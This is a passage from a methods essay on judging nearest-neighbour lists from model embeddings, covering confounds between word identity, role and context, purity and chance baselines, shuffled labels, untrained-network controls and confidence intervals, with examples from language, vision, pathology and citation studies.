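Nouns and verbs also tend to follow different words, as in "a walk" and "to walk", so the interaction might only reflect the preceding text. Houghton and colleagues tested this with a linear map that predicts each hidden state from the one just before it. They fitted the map on words outside their study, so it could learn how context carries over in general but nothing about "walk". At the last layer, the map explained 8–21% of the interaction across the six models and both of the grammatical distinctions they studied. They call the remaining 79–92% word-built, meaning that it depends on how the model processes that particular word. Replacing the linear map with a small neural network changed these shares by at most 3 percentage points. The shares varied more with depth, and in one of the two model families, context explained up to 44% of the interaction a quarter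 of the way through the layers.

The study decomposed averages and contains no neighbour lists. It is still useful for planning a retrieval test, because it indicates how large an effect to expect from each property.

### When role and identity multiply

A sum of vectors for the parts of an input cannot represent everything a model needs, such as the order of those parts. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give the example of a small network that has to reverse the sequence 2, 1, 7. If its hidden state were just the sum of one vector per digit, it would be identical for 2, 7, 1.

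Role-filler binding avoids this. The filler is the content, such as the digit 2, and the role is its place in the structure, such as first position. Binding takes the outer product f⊗r of the filler vector f and the role vector r, which is a table of every entry of f multiplied by every entry of r. The sum of the three bound pairs then represents the whole sequence.

Outer products have a simple rule for similarity. The dot product of f⊗r and f′⊗r′ is the sum of all terms f_a r_b f′_a r′_b, which factors into (f·f′)(r·r′). Dividing by the lengths gives

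cos(f⊗r, f′⊗r′) = cos(f, f′) × cos(r, r′).

If two fillers have a cosine of 0.9 and their roles have a cosine of 0.5, the combined cosine is the product of the two, 0.45. If the roles are at right angles, the combined cosine is zero even when the filler is the same. The noun "walk" and the verb "walk", which had a cosine of at least 0.6 in the additive model, would then be no more alike than two unrelated words.

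A small example shows how binding affects a neighbour search. Let walk = (1, 0), run = (0, 1), noun = (1, 0) and verb = (0, 1). Written as lists of four numbers, the bound vectors are (1, 0, 0, 0) for walk-noun, (0, 1, 0, 0) for walk-verb, (0, 0, 1, 0) for run-noun and (0, 0, 0, 1) for run-verb. The cosine between any two of them is zero, so a neighbour search ranks them in an arbitrary order that shows nothing about role. But a linear probe with the weights (1, 0, 1, 0) recovers role perfectly, giving 1 for both nouns and 0 for both verbs.

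Gayler makes the same point in *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*. He binds vectors by multiplying them entry by entry, so the result has no more entries than the originals. The vectors for "little star" and "big star" then have a dot product of zero, although both contain "star". This suits his purpose because a model can add the two vectors together without confusing the stars.

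Exact binding requires many dimensions, however. Qiu (2023), in *Tensor Products and Hyperdimensional Computing*, proved that a linear method can tell apart all pairs made from d items only if the vectors have at least d² dimensions. For 1,000 words, that means at least a million dimensions, but hidden states usually have a few thousand. So any binding in real models is likely to be approximate, with cosines that are small but not zero.

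Zhang and McCoy tested how well binding describes real vectors. They generated sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" from 77 occupations and five verbs. They then fitted bound role-filler pairs for subject, verb and object, followed by a linear map, to the sentences' vectors from six models. The fit explained over 90% of the variance in three embedding models and over 60% in three language models. This is good evidence that such vectors encode who did what, but it doesn't show whether role and filler are multiplied or added within each pair, because a linear map can turn the outer product of independent fillers and roles into their sum.

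Houghton and colleagues' decomposition is more informative here. If the vectors for 78 words and two classes were all at right angles and bound by outer products, the word and the interaction would each account for almost exactly half of the differences between the averages, and the shared class effect for less than 1%. A purely additive code would have no interaction. The measured interaction was 10–25% for nouns and verbs, and 5–9% when the classes were subject and object, so the vectors lie between the two models, closer to the additive one. Part of the interaction may not come from language, since small networks that Houghton and colleagues trained on an artificial, purely additive language sometimes developed a slight interaction too.

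Nearest-neighbour search can test whether a sentence vector binds words to their roles. "The actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" contain the same words, so their cosine is 1 if the vector is a plain sum of word vectors. If the vector is instead a sum of three orthogonal word-role pairs, the two sentences share only the verb's pair, and their cosine is 1/3. "The linguist will see the chef" shares two pairs with the first sentence, which gives a cosine of 2/3. Ranking the linguist sentence above the swapped one is therefore evidence that the vector encodes roles.

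### A pool in which the properties vary independently

We can tell which property produces a neighbour list only if the pool contains items that share one property with the query but not the others. The 400 uses of 40 words form one such crossed pool. Every word occurs in both roles and on every topic, so knowing one property doesn't help to guess another. The check then has four steps.

To tell identity, role and context apart, an experimenter can label each item for all three, confirm that every combination occurs, and search the full pool to see which property the top neighbours share. A second search can then either exclude the items that share this property with the query or include only those items, to see which of the remaining properties orders the results. If the top neighbours in the first search are uses of "walk", excluding them shows whether role or context has more effect on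 the ranking of other words, and searching only among them shows whether role and context separate uses of the same word.

A comparison distinguishes better between explanations when it includes a matched item and a distractor. The matched item shares the property in question with the query. The distractor is chosen so that, if the most likely rival explanation were true, it would be at least as similar to the query as the matched item is. In the table, the query is always "walk" as a noun in a text about hiking.

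| Question | Matched item | Distractor | Cosines in the additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does identity outweigh role and context together? | "walk" as a verb, text about robots | "climb" as a noun, text about hiking | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Does role count across different words? | "vote" as a noun, text about parliament | "vote" as a verb, text about parliament | 0.3 and 0 |
| Does context count when role is fixed? | "climb" as a noun, text about hiking | "climb" as a noun, text about share prices | 0.4 and 0.3 |

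In the second and third rows, the matched item and the distractor are the same word. Different words are never exactly at right angles, and some are closer than others. For example, "climb" is closer to "walk" than "vote" is, whatever its role. Using "vote" as both the matched item and the distractor cancels that difference. The third row is a less clean test because a climb on a hillside and a climb in share prices also differ in sense, so the experimenter has to decide in advance whether a change of sense counts as a change of context.

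Small choices about labels can introduce a confound. Houghton and colleagues treated "walk" and "walking" as separate items, and kept a form only if it occurred at least ten times as a noun and ten times as a verb. If they had pooled the two forms, the noun and verb uses could have contained different proportions of each token, and the embedding table alone could have separated the classes. The interaction at the embedding layer was close to zero, which confirmed that they had avoided this. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to word senses: if the form stays the same while the sense varies, word identity cannot explain any separation beyond the embedding layer.

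Static vectors provide a further control. In *Spying on your neighbors*, Klafka and Ettinger (2020) trained classifiers to test what the hidden state at one word encodes about the other words in its sentence. They generated five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge" and balanced the labels. To test whether the subject was singular or plural, they used past-tense verbs, because "questioned" has the same form in both cases. With GloVe, a set of word vectors that ignore context, the classifiers performed at chance for every word except the one that carried the property. With the hidden states of GPT, an early language model, they identified the subject's number almost perfectly at later words, so the information must have come from context. The control works just as well for neighbour lists. If the static vectors of the same items produce the same list, the list is no evidence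 about context.

Some properties cannot vary independently. A spoken word's sounds largely determine which word it is, so no pool can contain the same word with entirely different sounds. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) addresses this by subtracting from each vector the part that local speech sounds predict, then testing the remainder for word identity. The procedure removed most of the information about individual sounds, and the remainder still predicted the word. One could run a neighbour search on such remainders too. Subtraction is riskier than exclusion, though, because it removes only what the chosen prediction method can find, and it may also remove some of the wanted property.

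### Topic and function in word vectors

The best-known demonstration that neighbours can follow either topic or function is *Dependency-Based Word Embeddings* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014). Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec's skip-gram method on English Wikipedia several times, changing only what counted as a word's context. They replaced the usual context, the nearest few words on either side, with the words grammatically related to the word, each labelled with the name of the relation.

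Their example is the sentence "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope". With a window of two words on each side, the contexts of "discovers" are "Australian", "scientist", "star" and "with". The window includes "Australian", which has little to do with discovering, and misses "telescope". It also makes "discovers" a shared context of "scientist" and "star". When grammatical relations define the contexts instead, those of "discovers" are "scientist" as its subject, "star" as its object and "telescope" through the preposition "with". "Scientist" and "star" no longer share that context, because they have different relations to the verb.

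The table lists the five nearest words by cosine similarity for each of six queries. The middle column shows results from embeddings trained with a window of five words on each side.

| Query | Trained on nearby words | Trained on grammatical relations |
|---|---|---|
| batman | nightwing, aquaman, catwoman, superman, manhunter | superman, superboy, supergirl, catwoman, aquaman |
| hogwarts | dumbledore, hallows, half-blood, malfoy, snape | sunnydale, collinwood, calarts, greendale, millfield |
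| turing | nondeterministic, non-deterministic, computability, deterministic, finite-state | pauling, hotelling, heting, lessing, hamming |
| florida | gainesville, fla, jacksonville, tampa, lauderdale | texas, louisiana, georgia, california, carolina |
| object-oriented | aspect-oriented, smalltalk, event-driven, prolog, domain-specific | event-driven, domain-specific, rule-based, data-driven, human-centered |
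| dancing | singing, dance, dances, dancers, tap-dancing | singing, rapping, breakdancing, miming, busking |

For "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter novels, the window vectors return characters and books from the series, while the grammatical vectors return other schools. For "Florida", the window vectors return cities in Florida and the grammatical vectors return other American states. The neighbours of "Batman" are nearly the same with both, and Levy and Goldberg report that this is true of many words. Superheroes' names occur near one another, so the words that share Batman's topic also share its function. Queries like this can't show which of the two the vectors encode, however good the neighbours look.

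Each of these vectors represents a word across all its occurrences, so the pool has no second "florida" to retrieve. Identity still affects the results through variants of the query word. For example, "fla" is an abbreviation of Florida, and "dance", "dances" and "dancers" share a stem with their query. A study of topic would have to exclude these variants.

Window size matters in the same way. With two words on each side instead of five, Florida's neighbours were a mixture of "fla", "alabama", "gainesville", "tallahassee" and "texas".

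Six queries prove little, so Levy and Goldberg added a test on WordSim353, a collection of word pairs, some similar in function and others only related in topic. They ranked the pairs by cosine and measured how consistently the functionally similar ones came first. The grammatical vectors did best, then the window of two, then the window of five. A second collection gave a similar result. When the task was to put the related pairs first, the order reversed. This is much better evidence than the lists, because Levy and Goldberg did not pick the pairs.

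The neighbours in the "turing" row are scientists, or at least surnames, but they all end in "-ing". Levy and Goldberg suspect errors by the part-of-speech tagger, which may have mistaken the names for verb forms. They add that mathematicians without the ending appear further down the list. A reader who saw only the first five names might conclude that the vectors encode professions, when a spelling pattern was partly responsible for their selection.

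### How strongly identity shows in hidden states

A word's identity is easy to recover from hidden states, where each use of the word has its own vector. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Word Similarity* as groundwork for Word Confusion, a measure that treats two words as similar if a classifier mixes them up. They sampled 26,000 words from English Wikipedia and trained classifiers on vectors from the language model BERT, each to tell 1,000 words apart from a single example of each word. On new sentences, the classifiers named the right word about 90% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

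The classifiers were logistic regressions, which can give some directions more weight than others, so the 90% is not a success rate for cosine neighbours. But with one example per word, a classifier must rely mostly on closeness to that example, so a neighbour search would probably also do well. It is unsurprising that BERT's output still identifies the word, since the word is part of its input. In a pool with several uses of each word, other uses of the query word will therefore tend to rank highest.

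The figure also fits the smaller shares that Houghton and colleagues found, although they studied other models. A classifier can work even if identity makes up less than half of the vector, as long as two uses of a word are reliably closer than uses of different words. When the contexts are unrelated, a gap such as 0.28 against 0.02 can be enough.

Identity is weaker for very common words and for words with many senses. The error rate was 3% for words that occurred between 100 and 1,000 times in BERT's training data and 42% for those that occurred more than 10 million times. It was 4% for words with a single dictionary sense and 34% for those with more than ten. The two groups overlap because common words tend to have many senses. A crossed pool built from very common words may therefore make context look more important than a pool built from rare words would, so a fair comparison needs both.

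The line between identity and context is less clear for rare words, which BERT splits into pieces. For example, "intermission" becomes "inter" and "mission". In this experiment, Zhou and colleagues used only the vector of the first piece, even though words such as "intermission" and "interwar" share that piece. Split words still had an error rate of only 4%, against 17% for words that BERT keeps whole. BERT reads in both directions, so the vector at "inter" also encoded the piece that follows. The classifier therefore identified split words partly from context, because the later pieces of a word are context for the first.

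### Football players and roles

Football is harder to study in this way because most players keep to one role. *EventGPT* (Lee, So and colleagues, 2025) trained a model similar in design to ScoutGPT on five English Premier League seasons, covering 1,221 players. The model predicts the next event in a match, including an estimate of how much the player's involvement adds to the team's prospects. As in ScoutGPT, the player's identity is an input but not a prediction target. The resulting player vectors formed separate groups for defenders, midfielders and attackers, with wing-backs between defenders and wingers, although the training data contained no position labels.

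The evidence for these groups is a t-SNE plot, which reduces vectors to two dimensions while keeping close neighbours together as far as possible. The plot can exaggerate the gaps between groups, and it does not show how many of a player's nearest neighbours in the original space share his role. The absence of labels is also less significant than it seems, because the locations of a player's touches alone could produce the groups.

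Each player also has only one vector, which makes a full crossing of identity with role impossible. A partial test would compare role with team: exclude team-mates from the pool and see whether players in the same position still lead, then exclude players in the same position and see whether team-mates do. Players who changed position would offer a stronger test if the model had a separate vector for each season. (Whether a model can recognise players it never saw in training is a different matter.)

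Lee and colleagues used cosine similarity to look for replacements for Saka, then substituted each candidate's identity for his in the match situations he faced in 2023/24. Four of the results show that similarity rank and predicted value agree only loosely.

| Player | Similarity rank to Saka | Predicted value in Saka's situations |
|---|---|---|
| Mohamed Salah | 4 | 19.78 |
| Noni Madueke | 5 | 19.36 |
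| Bryan Mbeumo | 7 | 11.80 |
| Riyad Mahrez | 16 | 17.50 |

The model predicted 18.59 for Saka. Mbeumo is a closer neighbour than Mahrez but has a far lower predicted value. The predicted value may depend on only a small part of the vector, so this is not a fault in the search. These values are predictions rather than results of real transfers, so they are evidence about the model and not about who would have been the better signing.

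### Game frames and the flickering weapon

*LeCuration* (Sengupta, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the reverse case, in which context dominates and an item gets lost. The researchers trained a small model on recordings of the shooting game Counter-Strike: Global Offensive. The model turns each frame into a vector of 196 numbers and predicts the next frame's vector from the previous six and the player's key presses. To see what the vectors contain, the researchers let the model predict a whole sequence, replaced each predicted vector with its nearest neighbour among a million real frames, and played the frames as a video. The scene, viewing direction and lighting matched the original recording, but the weapon in the player's hand changed from frame to frame.

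They offer two explanations. The weapon fills only a small part of the screen, so getting it wrong hardly affects the training score, and players switch weapons or fire much less often than they move and turn. In the additive model, the scene has a large squared weight and the weapon has a tiny one, so the scene mostly determines which neighbours are retrieved, and their weapons are almost random.

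The video's queries were predictions, so it cannot show on its own that the vectors lack the weapon. The model might encode weapons well but predict them badly. This is less likely because, when Sengupta and colleagues grouped the vectors of real frames, one group contained the same place from the same angle with different weapons. But the vectors could still encode the weapon with a small weight. The crossed design can test this directly by taking real frames from one spot and one viewing angle, with several weapons, and checking whether frames with the same weapon are nearest to each other. The pool should again leave out frames from the query's own recording.

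The search used Euclidean distance rather than cosine similarity, and the study reports no success rate for the search. The choice of measure probably matters little, because training pushed the vectors towards a distribution that spreads equally in all directions. With 196 dimensions, such vectors would differ in length by only about 5%, so the two measures would produce nearly the same ranking.

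## Scoring the neighbour lists

Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, tested image models trained on pictures without captions or labels. They gave the models pictures of single written words and searched for each word's nearest neighbours. For "petrol", DINOv3-H ranked the synonym "gasoline" first, ahead of the lookalikes "patrol" and "patio". But across the 150 synonym pairs in the main test, the synonym was among the ten nearest words only 6% of the time.

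A printed example shows that a model can produce a good neighbour list, but it is little evidence of how often the model does so. If a model produces a sensible list for one query in five, someone who tries 50 queries has a 98% chance of finding at least five good lists, enough to fill a table. Choosing the queries at random removes this selection bias, but five queries are still too few to estimate the success rate well. A model that succeeds on 70% of queries will succeed on all five about 17% of the time.

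### Fixing queries, labels and k before looking

The best protection is to choose the queries, labels and k before seeing any list. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) recommends entering the hypotheses, design and analysis plan on a website that timestamps them. For a small in-house check, a dated file is enough.

The queries should be a random sample or a deliberately balanced one. Schnabel, Labutov and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation methods for unsupervised word embeddings*, drew 100 query words from ten categories of the dictionary database WordNet. They balanced abstract and concrete categories, covered four parts of speech, and included three rare words in every ten. A different mix of queries could have changed the ranking of the six embedding methods they compared, because one did disproportionately badly on adverbs and another did much worse on concrete words than on abstract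 ones.

Labels chosen after the search tend to favour the model. DINOv3-H's third neighbour for "germany" was "edelweiss", and a reader who wants the model to succeed will find a connection. The labels should come from a source independent of the vectors, and they also need to be checked for errors. *Efficient, Validation-Free Intrinsic Quality Estimation for Large-Scale Face Recognition Datasets* (2026) uses the agreement between neighbours' labels to judge the dataset instead of the model, because agreement falls when labels are wrong or when one person's photographs appear under two names. A low score may therefore result from errors in the labels.

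One can choose a fixed k or set k by a rule. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), which compares models for tissue images, uses a rule. It finds the k between 1 and 91 at which each model's neighbours best predict the biological class, then evaluates every model at the median of these values.

### Purity, partner retrieval and overlap

Neighbour purity is the share of a query's k nearest neighbours that have the same label as the query, averaged over all queries. If three of an animal word's ten nearest neighbours are also animal words, that query scores 0.3. The measure needs a label for every item in the pool. The highest possible average is below 1 if any query shares its label with fewer than k other items in the pool.

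Partner retrieval suits queries with one right answer, such as "berlin" for "germany". The score is the share of queries whose partner appears among the k nearest neighbours. With n candidates, a random list of k contains the partner with probability k/n. The score also depends on the direction of the search, because a word can be close to its partner and still have many closer neighbours. When Gjølbye and colleagues searched from capitals to countries instead of the reverse, the score fell for the two largest DINOv3 models and rose for CLIP.

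The other two measures compare two lists for the same query, for example from two layers or two models. If two lists of k items have s items in common, the simplest measure of overlap is s/k. The Jaccard index divides s by the number of different items in the two lists together. That number is 2k − s, because adding the lists counts the shared items twice:

J = s / (2k − s).

Two lists of ten that share four items have an overlap of 0.40 but a Jaccard index of 4/16 = 0.25. Someone who compares a figure from one paper with a figure from another has to convert first. Multiplying out gives J(2k − s) = s, and therefore

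s = 2kJ / (1 + J).

With k = 10 and a Jaccard index of J = 0.25, the number of shared items is s = 5/1.25 = 4. The conversion is exact for a single query but not for an average over queries. If one query's lists match completely and another's have no items in common, the average Jaccard index is 0.5, which converts to 6.7 shared items, while the true average is 5.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić proved in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that two unrelated sets of vectors for n items have an expected overlap s/k of k/(n − 1). For the 1,561 entries in the word-picture study and k = 10, this is 0.6%. The neighbours from the two largest DINOv3 models overlapped with those from text models by 12–14%, about 20 times chance. But image models that showed no sign of encoding word meaning also reached up to 5%, probably because words with similar spelling are close in both kinds of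 model, so 5% is a more useful baseline than chance.

### The chance rate

Random neighbours also share the query's label some of the time. If label c makes up a share p_c of the pool, a random query carries it with probability p_c, and so does a random neighbour. Both carry it with probability p_c². Adding this up over all labels gives the chance rate of purity:

chance = Σ p_c².

If one label has a share of 0.6 in the pool and four others have 0.1 each, the chance rate is 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40. A purity of 0.50 is then only 0.10 above what random neighbours would give, which is weak evidence that the vectors encode the label. With five equally common labels, the chance rate would be 0.20 and the same purity would be much stronger evidence.

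Excluding the query from a small pool lowers the chance rate slightly. Gjølbye and colleagues used 384 nouns in six categories of 64, so each query had 63 matching words among 383 candidates. The chance rate is 63/383 = 0.164, a little less than 1/6.

*Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (Stepurko and Laulainen, 2026) compares purities with different chance rates by computing (purity − chance)/(1 − chance), which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect purity. The example above scores 0.10/0.60 = 0.17.

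An average can still hide differences between labels. In the example, chance is 0.6 for queries with the large label and 0.1 for the others. An overall purity of 0.50 could come from 0.60 for the large label and 0.35 for the small ones, which would mean the vectors separate only the small labels. It could also come from about 0.77 for the large label and 0.10 for the small ones, with the small labels at chance. Reporting purity and chance for each label distinguishes these cases.

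*MGKDB* (2026), which presents a database of simulated turbulence in fusion plasmas, reports agreement for each class in this way, on a two-dimensional map of its simulations. A looser score, based on the most common label in each neighbourhood, would suggest much higher agreement for two of the classes. The points in those two classes lie inside a larger population with other labels.

### Shuffled labels

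Shuffling the labels estimates the purity expected by chance without a formula. Each shuffle keeps the vectors and neighbour lists fixed, randomly reassigns the labels, and recomputes the purity. A few thousand repetitions show which scores to expect if the labels are unrelated to the vectors. If r of R shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is (r + 1)/(R + 1), so the smallest p-value that 2,000 shuffles can give is about 0.0005.

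A plain shuffle breaks every link between labels and vectors, including links that run through a third property of no interest. Shuffling only within groups that share that property holds it constant. *EuclidFM* (2026), which presents a model for an astronomical survey, tested whether point-like sources of light cluster together by shuffling the "point-like" labels only among sources in the same field and of similar brightness. In another comparison, large sources seemed to have more neighbours with a warning flag, but a shuffled baseline gave a similar difference. Large sources tend to lie near other large sources and get flags more often, which is enough to produce the pattern.

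Each shuffle should repeat any selection used to produce the real score. Gröger and colleagues point out that the best score over many pairs of layers rises with the number of pairs, even when two models have nothing in common. To correct for this, they also take the best score over all pairs in each shuffle, and compare the real best score with those from the shuffles.

### Untrained networks

A network with random weights still preserves some properties of its input. Similar pictures get similar vectors, and so do sentences with many words in common. Purity above chance may therefore not be a result of training at all.

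*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The paper's AI counterpart used BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple probe of the hidden states could still predict better than chance whether a sentence was positive. Correcting for the number of tests removes some false findings of this kind, but not effects that are well above chance and no larger than in a random network. Ruling those out requires a random network as the baseline.

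How much training adds can vary by property within one model. Stepurko and Laulainen probed two models that had learned to predict energies and forces in materials, then repeated the probes with random weights. Training made an especially large difference for a crystal's stability, its band gap and the symmetry class of its lattice. A control for one property therefore can't replace a control for another.

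### Surface features

Another baseline replaces the model's vectors with crude ones, such as counts of the words in a text or the average colour of a picture, and runs the same search. If the crude vectors reach the same purity, the model's neighbours are no evidence that its vectors encode anything beyond such simple features.

Laboratories stain tissue differently, so images from one medical centre look alike in ways unrelated to disease. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) ran 2,000 image patches from five cancer types and five centres through ten models. For each patch, they found the 50 nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, then divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. The chance rate is 0.21 for both, so a ratio of 1 means that cancer type and centre influence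 the neighbours equally.

The ratio was below 1 in nine of the ten models, and the best model reached only 1.2. Phikon-v2 had a ratio of 0.74. When its nearest neighbours pointed to the wrong cancer type, more than 95% of the closest misleading ones came from the query's own centre, compared with 20% by chance. Yet a linear classifier on the same vectors identified the cancer type 83% of the time, so someone who scored only cancer type could easily have missed the centre's influence.

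A neighbour that shares both the query's biological class (such as cancer type) and its centre doesn't show which of the two made the embeddings similar. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* therefore uses a newer index that counts only neighbours of the same class from another centre and neighbours of another class from the same centre. The index is the first count divided by the sum of both. It also excludes neighbours from the query's own physical unit, such as the same slide.

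### Confidence intervals over queries

The queries are a sample, so every score needs a confidence interval. For partner retrieval with success rate p on n independent queries, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). DINOv3-H retrieved the capital for 36 of 60 countries, which gives a rate of 0.60, a standard error of 0.063 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.72. With five queries and the same success rate, the standard error would be 0.22.

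For purity, a bootstrap is more convenient. It draws as many queries as the original set contains, with repeats allowed, and computes their average purity. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages gives the interval. The pool has to stay unchanged, because if it were resampled too, a query drawn twice would find its own copy as its nearest neighbour. Gjølbye and colleagues avoid this by drawing 80% of the words without repeats, searching only among those, and rescaling the spread. If several queries share a source, such as patches from one slide, the bootstrap should draw whole sources. None of these intervals accounts for how much the score would change if the model were retrained.

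### What image models know about written words

Gjølbye and colleagues applied most of these controls to 14 models. They placed 1,481 words and names and 80 invented words on the same 96 photographs. They subtracted the vector of a matching picture with scrambled letters from each picture's vector, averaged these differences over the photographs, and then subtracted the mean of the whole vocabulary. Purity is measured on 384 nouns in categories such as animals and foods, and on 192 brands in six industries. Partner retrieval searches all 1,560 other entries. Every score in the table uses the ten nearest neighbours.

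| Model | Noun purity | Brand purity | Capital found | Synonym found | Word with one letter changed found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-7B, pictures only | 0.308 | 0.334 | 60% | 10% | 62% |
| DINOv3-H, pictures only | 0.269 | 0.351 | 60% | 6% | 61% |
| DINOv3-B, pictures only | 0.194 | 0.184 | 0% | 0% | 65% |
| CLIP-B, pictures and captions | 0.297 | 0.343 | 55% | 20% | 85% |
| Untrained network | 0.183 | 0.183 | 2% | 1% | 33% |
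| Qwen3-8B, a text model | 0.711 | 0.743 | 97% | 74% | 24% |
| Chance | 0.164 | 0.162 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

(The last column also includes a few pairs that differ by an added or missing letter.)

Chance is too low a baseline, because even an untrained network beats it. The untrained network found 33% of the words that differ by one letter, since changing one letter leaves most of the picture the same. Its noun purity was also higher than that of labels shuffled among words of similar length, with a p-value of 0.04. The small model DINOv3-B had a noun purity of 0.194, within one standard error of the untrained network's 0.183, although its p-value of 0.001 on the same test would look like a discovery on its own.

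DINOv3-7B's noun purity, by contrast, exceeds the untrained network's by more than five standard errors. Spelling is unlikely to explain this. The researchers sorted the words into four groups by spelling, each with the same number of words from every category. When they restricted the neighbours to the query's own group, both large models still did better than the untrained network. Countries and their capitals also share hardly more letters than random pairs of the same length, so the 60% result is strong evidence that the vectors encode which capital belongs to which country.

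The effect on categories is modest. About three in ten of a noun's neighbours share its category, compared with seven in ten for the text model. The evidence on synonyms is weaker. The synonym was closer to the query than the one-letter lookalike in 14 of 150 cases for DINOv3-H and 17 for DINOv3-7B. The synonym was closer than the antonym in 27 of 50 cases for DINOv3-H and 23 for DINOv3-7B, about what would be expected by chance. The pair "petrol" and "gasoline" was an exception.

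### *Topic Is Not Agenda*

A neighbour list can also score far above chance when most of its entries are wrong. In *Topic Is Not Agenda*, Yoo (2026) tested four text-embedding models on the titles and abstracts of 1.6 million scientific papers, 200,000 from each of eight domains. For each paper, the search returned the nearest neighbours from the same domain. Yoo derived the labels from citations, linking papers that cite each other, share at least three references, or appear together in the reference lists of at least three other papers. An algorithm then divided this network into densely linked clusters, which Yoo calls sub-fields, and split the larger ones into research agendas.

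Averaged over the domains, 45–52% of the top ten neighbours shared the query's sub-field, depending on the model, but only 15–21% shared its agenda. The chance rates were 0.16–2.63% for sub-fields and 0.009–0.046% for agendas, depending on the domain. Yoo describes the results as shares of the top ten, but the formula in the paper gives the rate at the tenth place alone, counting the query as the first. If the figures follow the formula, the share over the whole list would be higher, because the nearest neighbour shared the agenda in 36–44% of cases. The results for Google's Gemini embedding in two domains show how different the same lists can look.

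| Domain and level | Chance | Same label as the query | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, sub-field | 2.63% | 68.1% | 26 |
| Physics, agenda | 0.046% | 32.2% | about 700 |
| Biomedical, sub-field | 0.16% | 31.8% | 198 |
| Biomedical, agenda | 0.009% | 11.5% | about 1,300 |

The biomedical agendas score highest in the table as a multiple of chance, but lowest by the share of neighbours that are correct. The multiple is large because the chance rate is so small. Chance at the agenda level in biology is 0.0115%, which means a typical query has about 23 papers from its agenda in a pool of 200,000, and a random list of ten contains 0.001 of them on average. A list with two is about 1,700 times better than chance, even though the other eight papers come from other agendas. The multiple is relevant to whether the vectors encode the agenda at all, but a person who wants to rely on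 the list needs the share of correct neighbours.

The embeddings carry some information about agendas, though not enough to fill the neighbour lists with papers from the same agenda, so Yoo's conclusion that they "stop working" at that level is too strong. Every agenda lies inside one sub-field, so neighbours can't share an agenda more often than they share a sub-field, and some drop is inevitable. A fairer test looks only at neighbours in the right sub-field. In biology, 46.4% of Gemini's neighbours shared the sub-field and 18.0% shared the agenda, so 39% of those in the right sub-field were also in the right agenda. Two random papers from the same sub-field share an agenda only 2.5% of the time (0.0115/0.456).

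A perfect score was also impossible for many queries. Agendas with more than one paper had 19 papers on average in the full network of 3.58 million, and the search pool kept fewer than half of those papers. A query from an agenda of average size would then have only seven or eight correct answers to fill ten places. Yoo does not report the highest possible score, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the embeddings.

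The result also depends on treating citation clusters as the truth. Yoo read the neighbour lists of 16 queries to check the clusters. For a query paper on the ultraviolet spectra of a class of young stars, all ten neighbours were about the same class of stars, but nine used other methods, such as X-ray observation, and belonged to other agendas. Those nine may well be misses for a specialist in ultraviolet spectra, but the search should return them to someone writing a review of these stars. Yoo also acknowledges that assigning each paper to only one agenda overstates the disagreement for papers that span two.

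*A principled methodology for comparing relatedness measures for clustering publications* (Waltman, Boyack and colleagues, 2019) uses a text measure to judge citation-based clusters and a citation measure to judge text-based clusters, since neither source is a neutral standard. *Multiplex coupling* (2026) reviews later comparisons. Boyack and Klavans found that citation-based and text-based clusters of nine million biomedical documents differed more in content than in accuracy. Xie and Waltman found only weak relations between citation clusters and text-derived topics in cardiovascular research. Some disagreement between text neighbours and citation clusters is therefore normal and need not be an error in either.

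Yoo's test of other search methods has a similar limitation. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 extracted candidate agendas from highly cited papers, and Yoo kept the ten in each domain that matched the most papers. On these 80 agendas, Gemini's top result was in the right agenda 50.6% of the time. A plain word search re-ranked by citation counts reached 59.6%, but the labels also came from citations, which may favour a method that uses them. However, SPECTER2, one of the four embedding models, was trained on citations and was still the weakest in the main test, so using citations is not enough to score well on these labels.

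The comparison with plain word search is more informative about the embeddings. BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, scored 39.3%. Two of the four models, SPECTER2 and the smallest general-purpose model, scored about the same, at 39.7% and 39.6%.

### Human and model judges

Often no labels exist, so someone has to judge whether the neighbours make sense. The judge should not know which model produced which list. Schnabel and colleagues took the neighbours at ranks 1, 5 and 50 from six embedding methods and showed them to paid raters without the methods' names. For each of the 300 combinations of query and rank, a median of seven raters chose the word most similar to the query. A version of word2vec won overall, but GloVe did better at rank 50. This forced choice ranks the methods but can't show that any of the lists is good, because raters have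 to choose a word even when all six are poor.

In a second experiment, Schnabel and colleagues mixed the query and its two nearest neighbours with an intruder, a word ranked 100th or lower among the query's neighbours, and asked raters to find the word that didn't belong. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, which provides an absolute standard, and all six methods did better. The intruder had to be about as common as the other three words, or raters could have spotted it by its rarity. A method can still score well because its more distant neighbours are unusually bad, which makes the intruder obvious.

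A whole list can also serve as a decoy. The judge sees some lists that belong to other queries, and the share of these that it accepts is its chance rate. If a judge accepts 68% of the real lists and 40% of the decoys, the 68% alone is misleading. This control was missing when GPT-5 judged the LatentLens neighbours.

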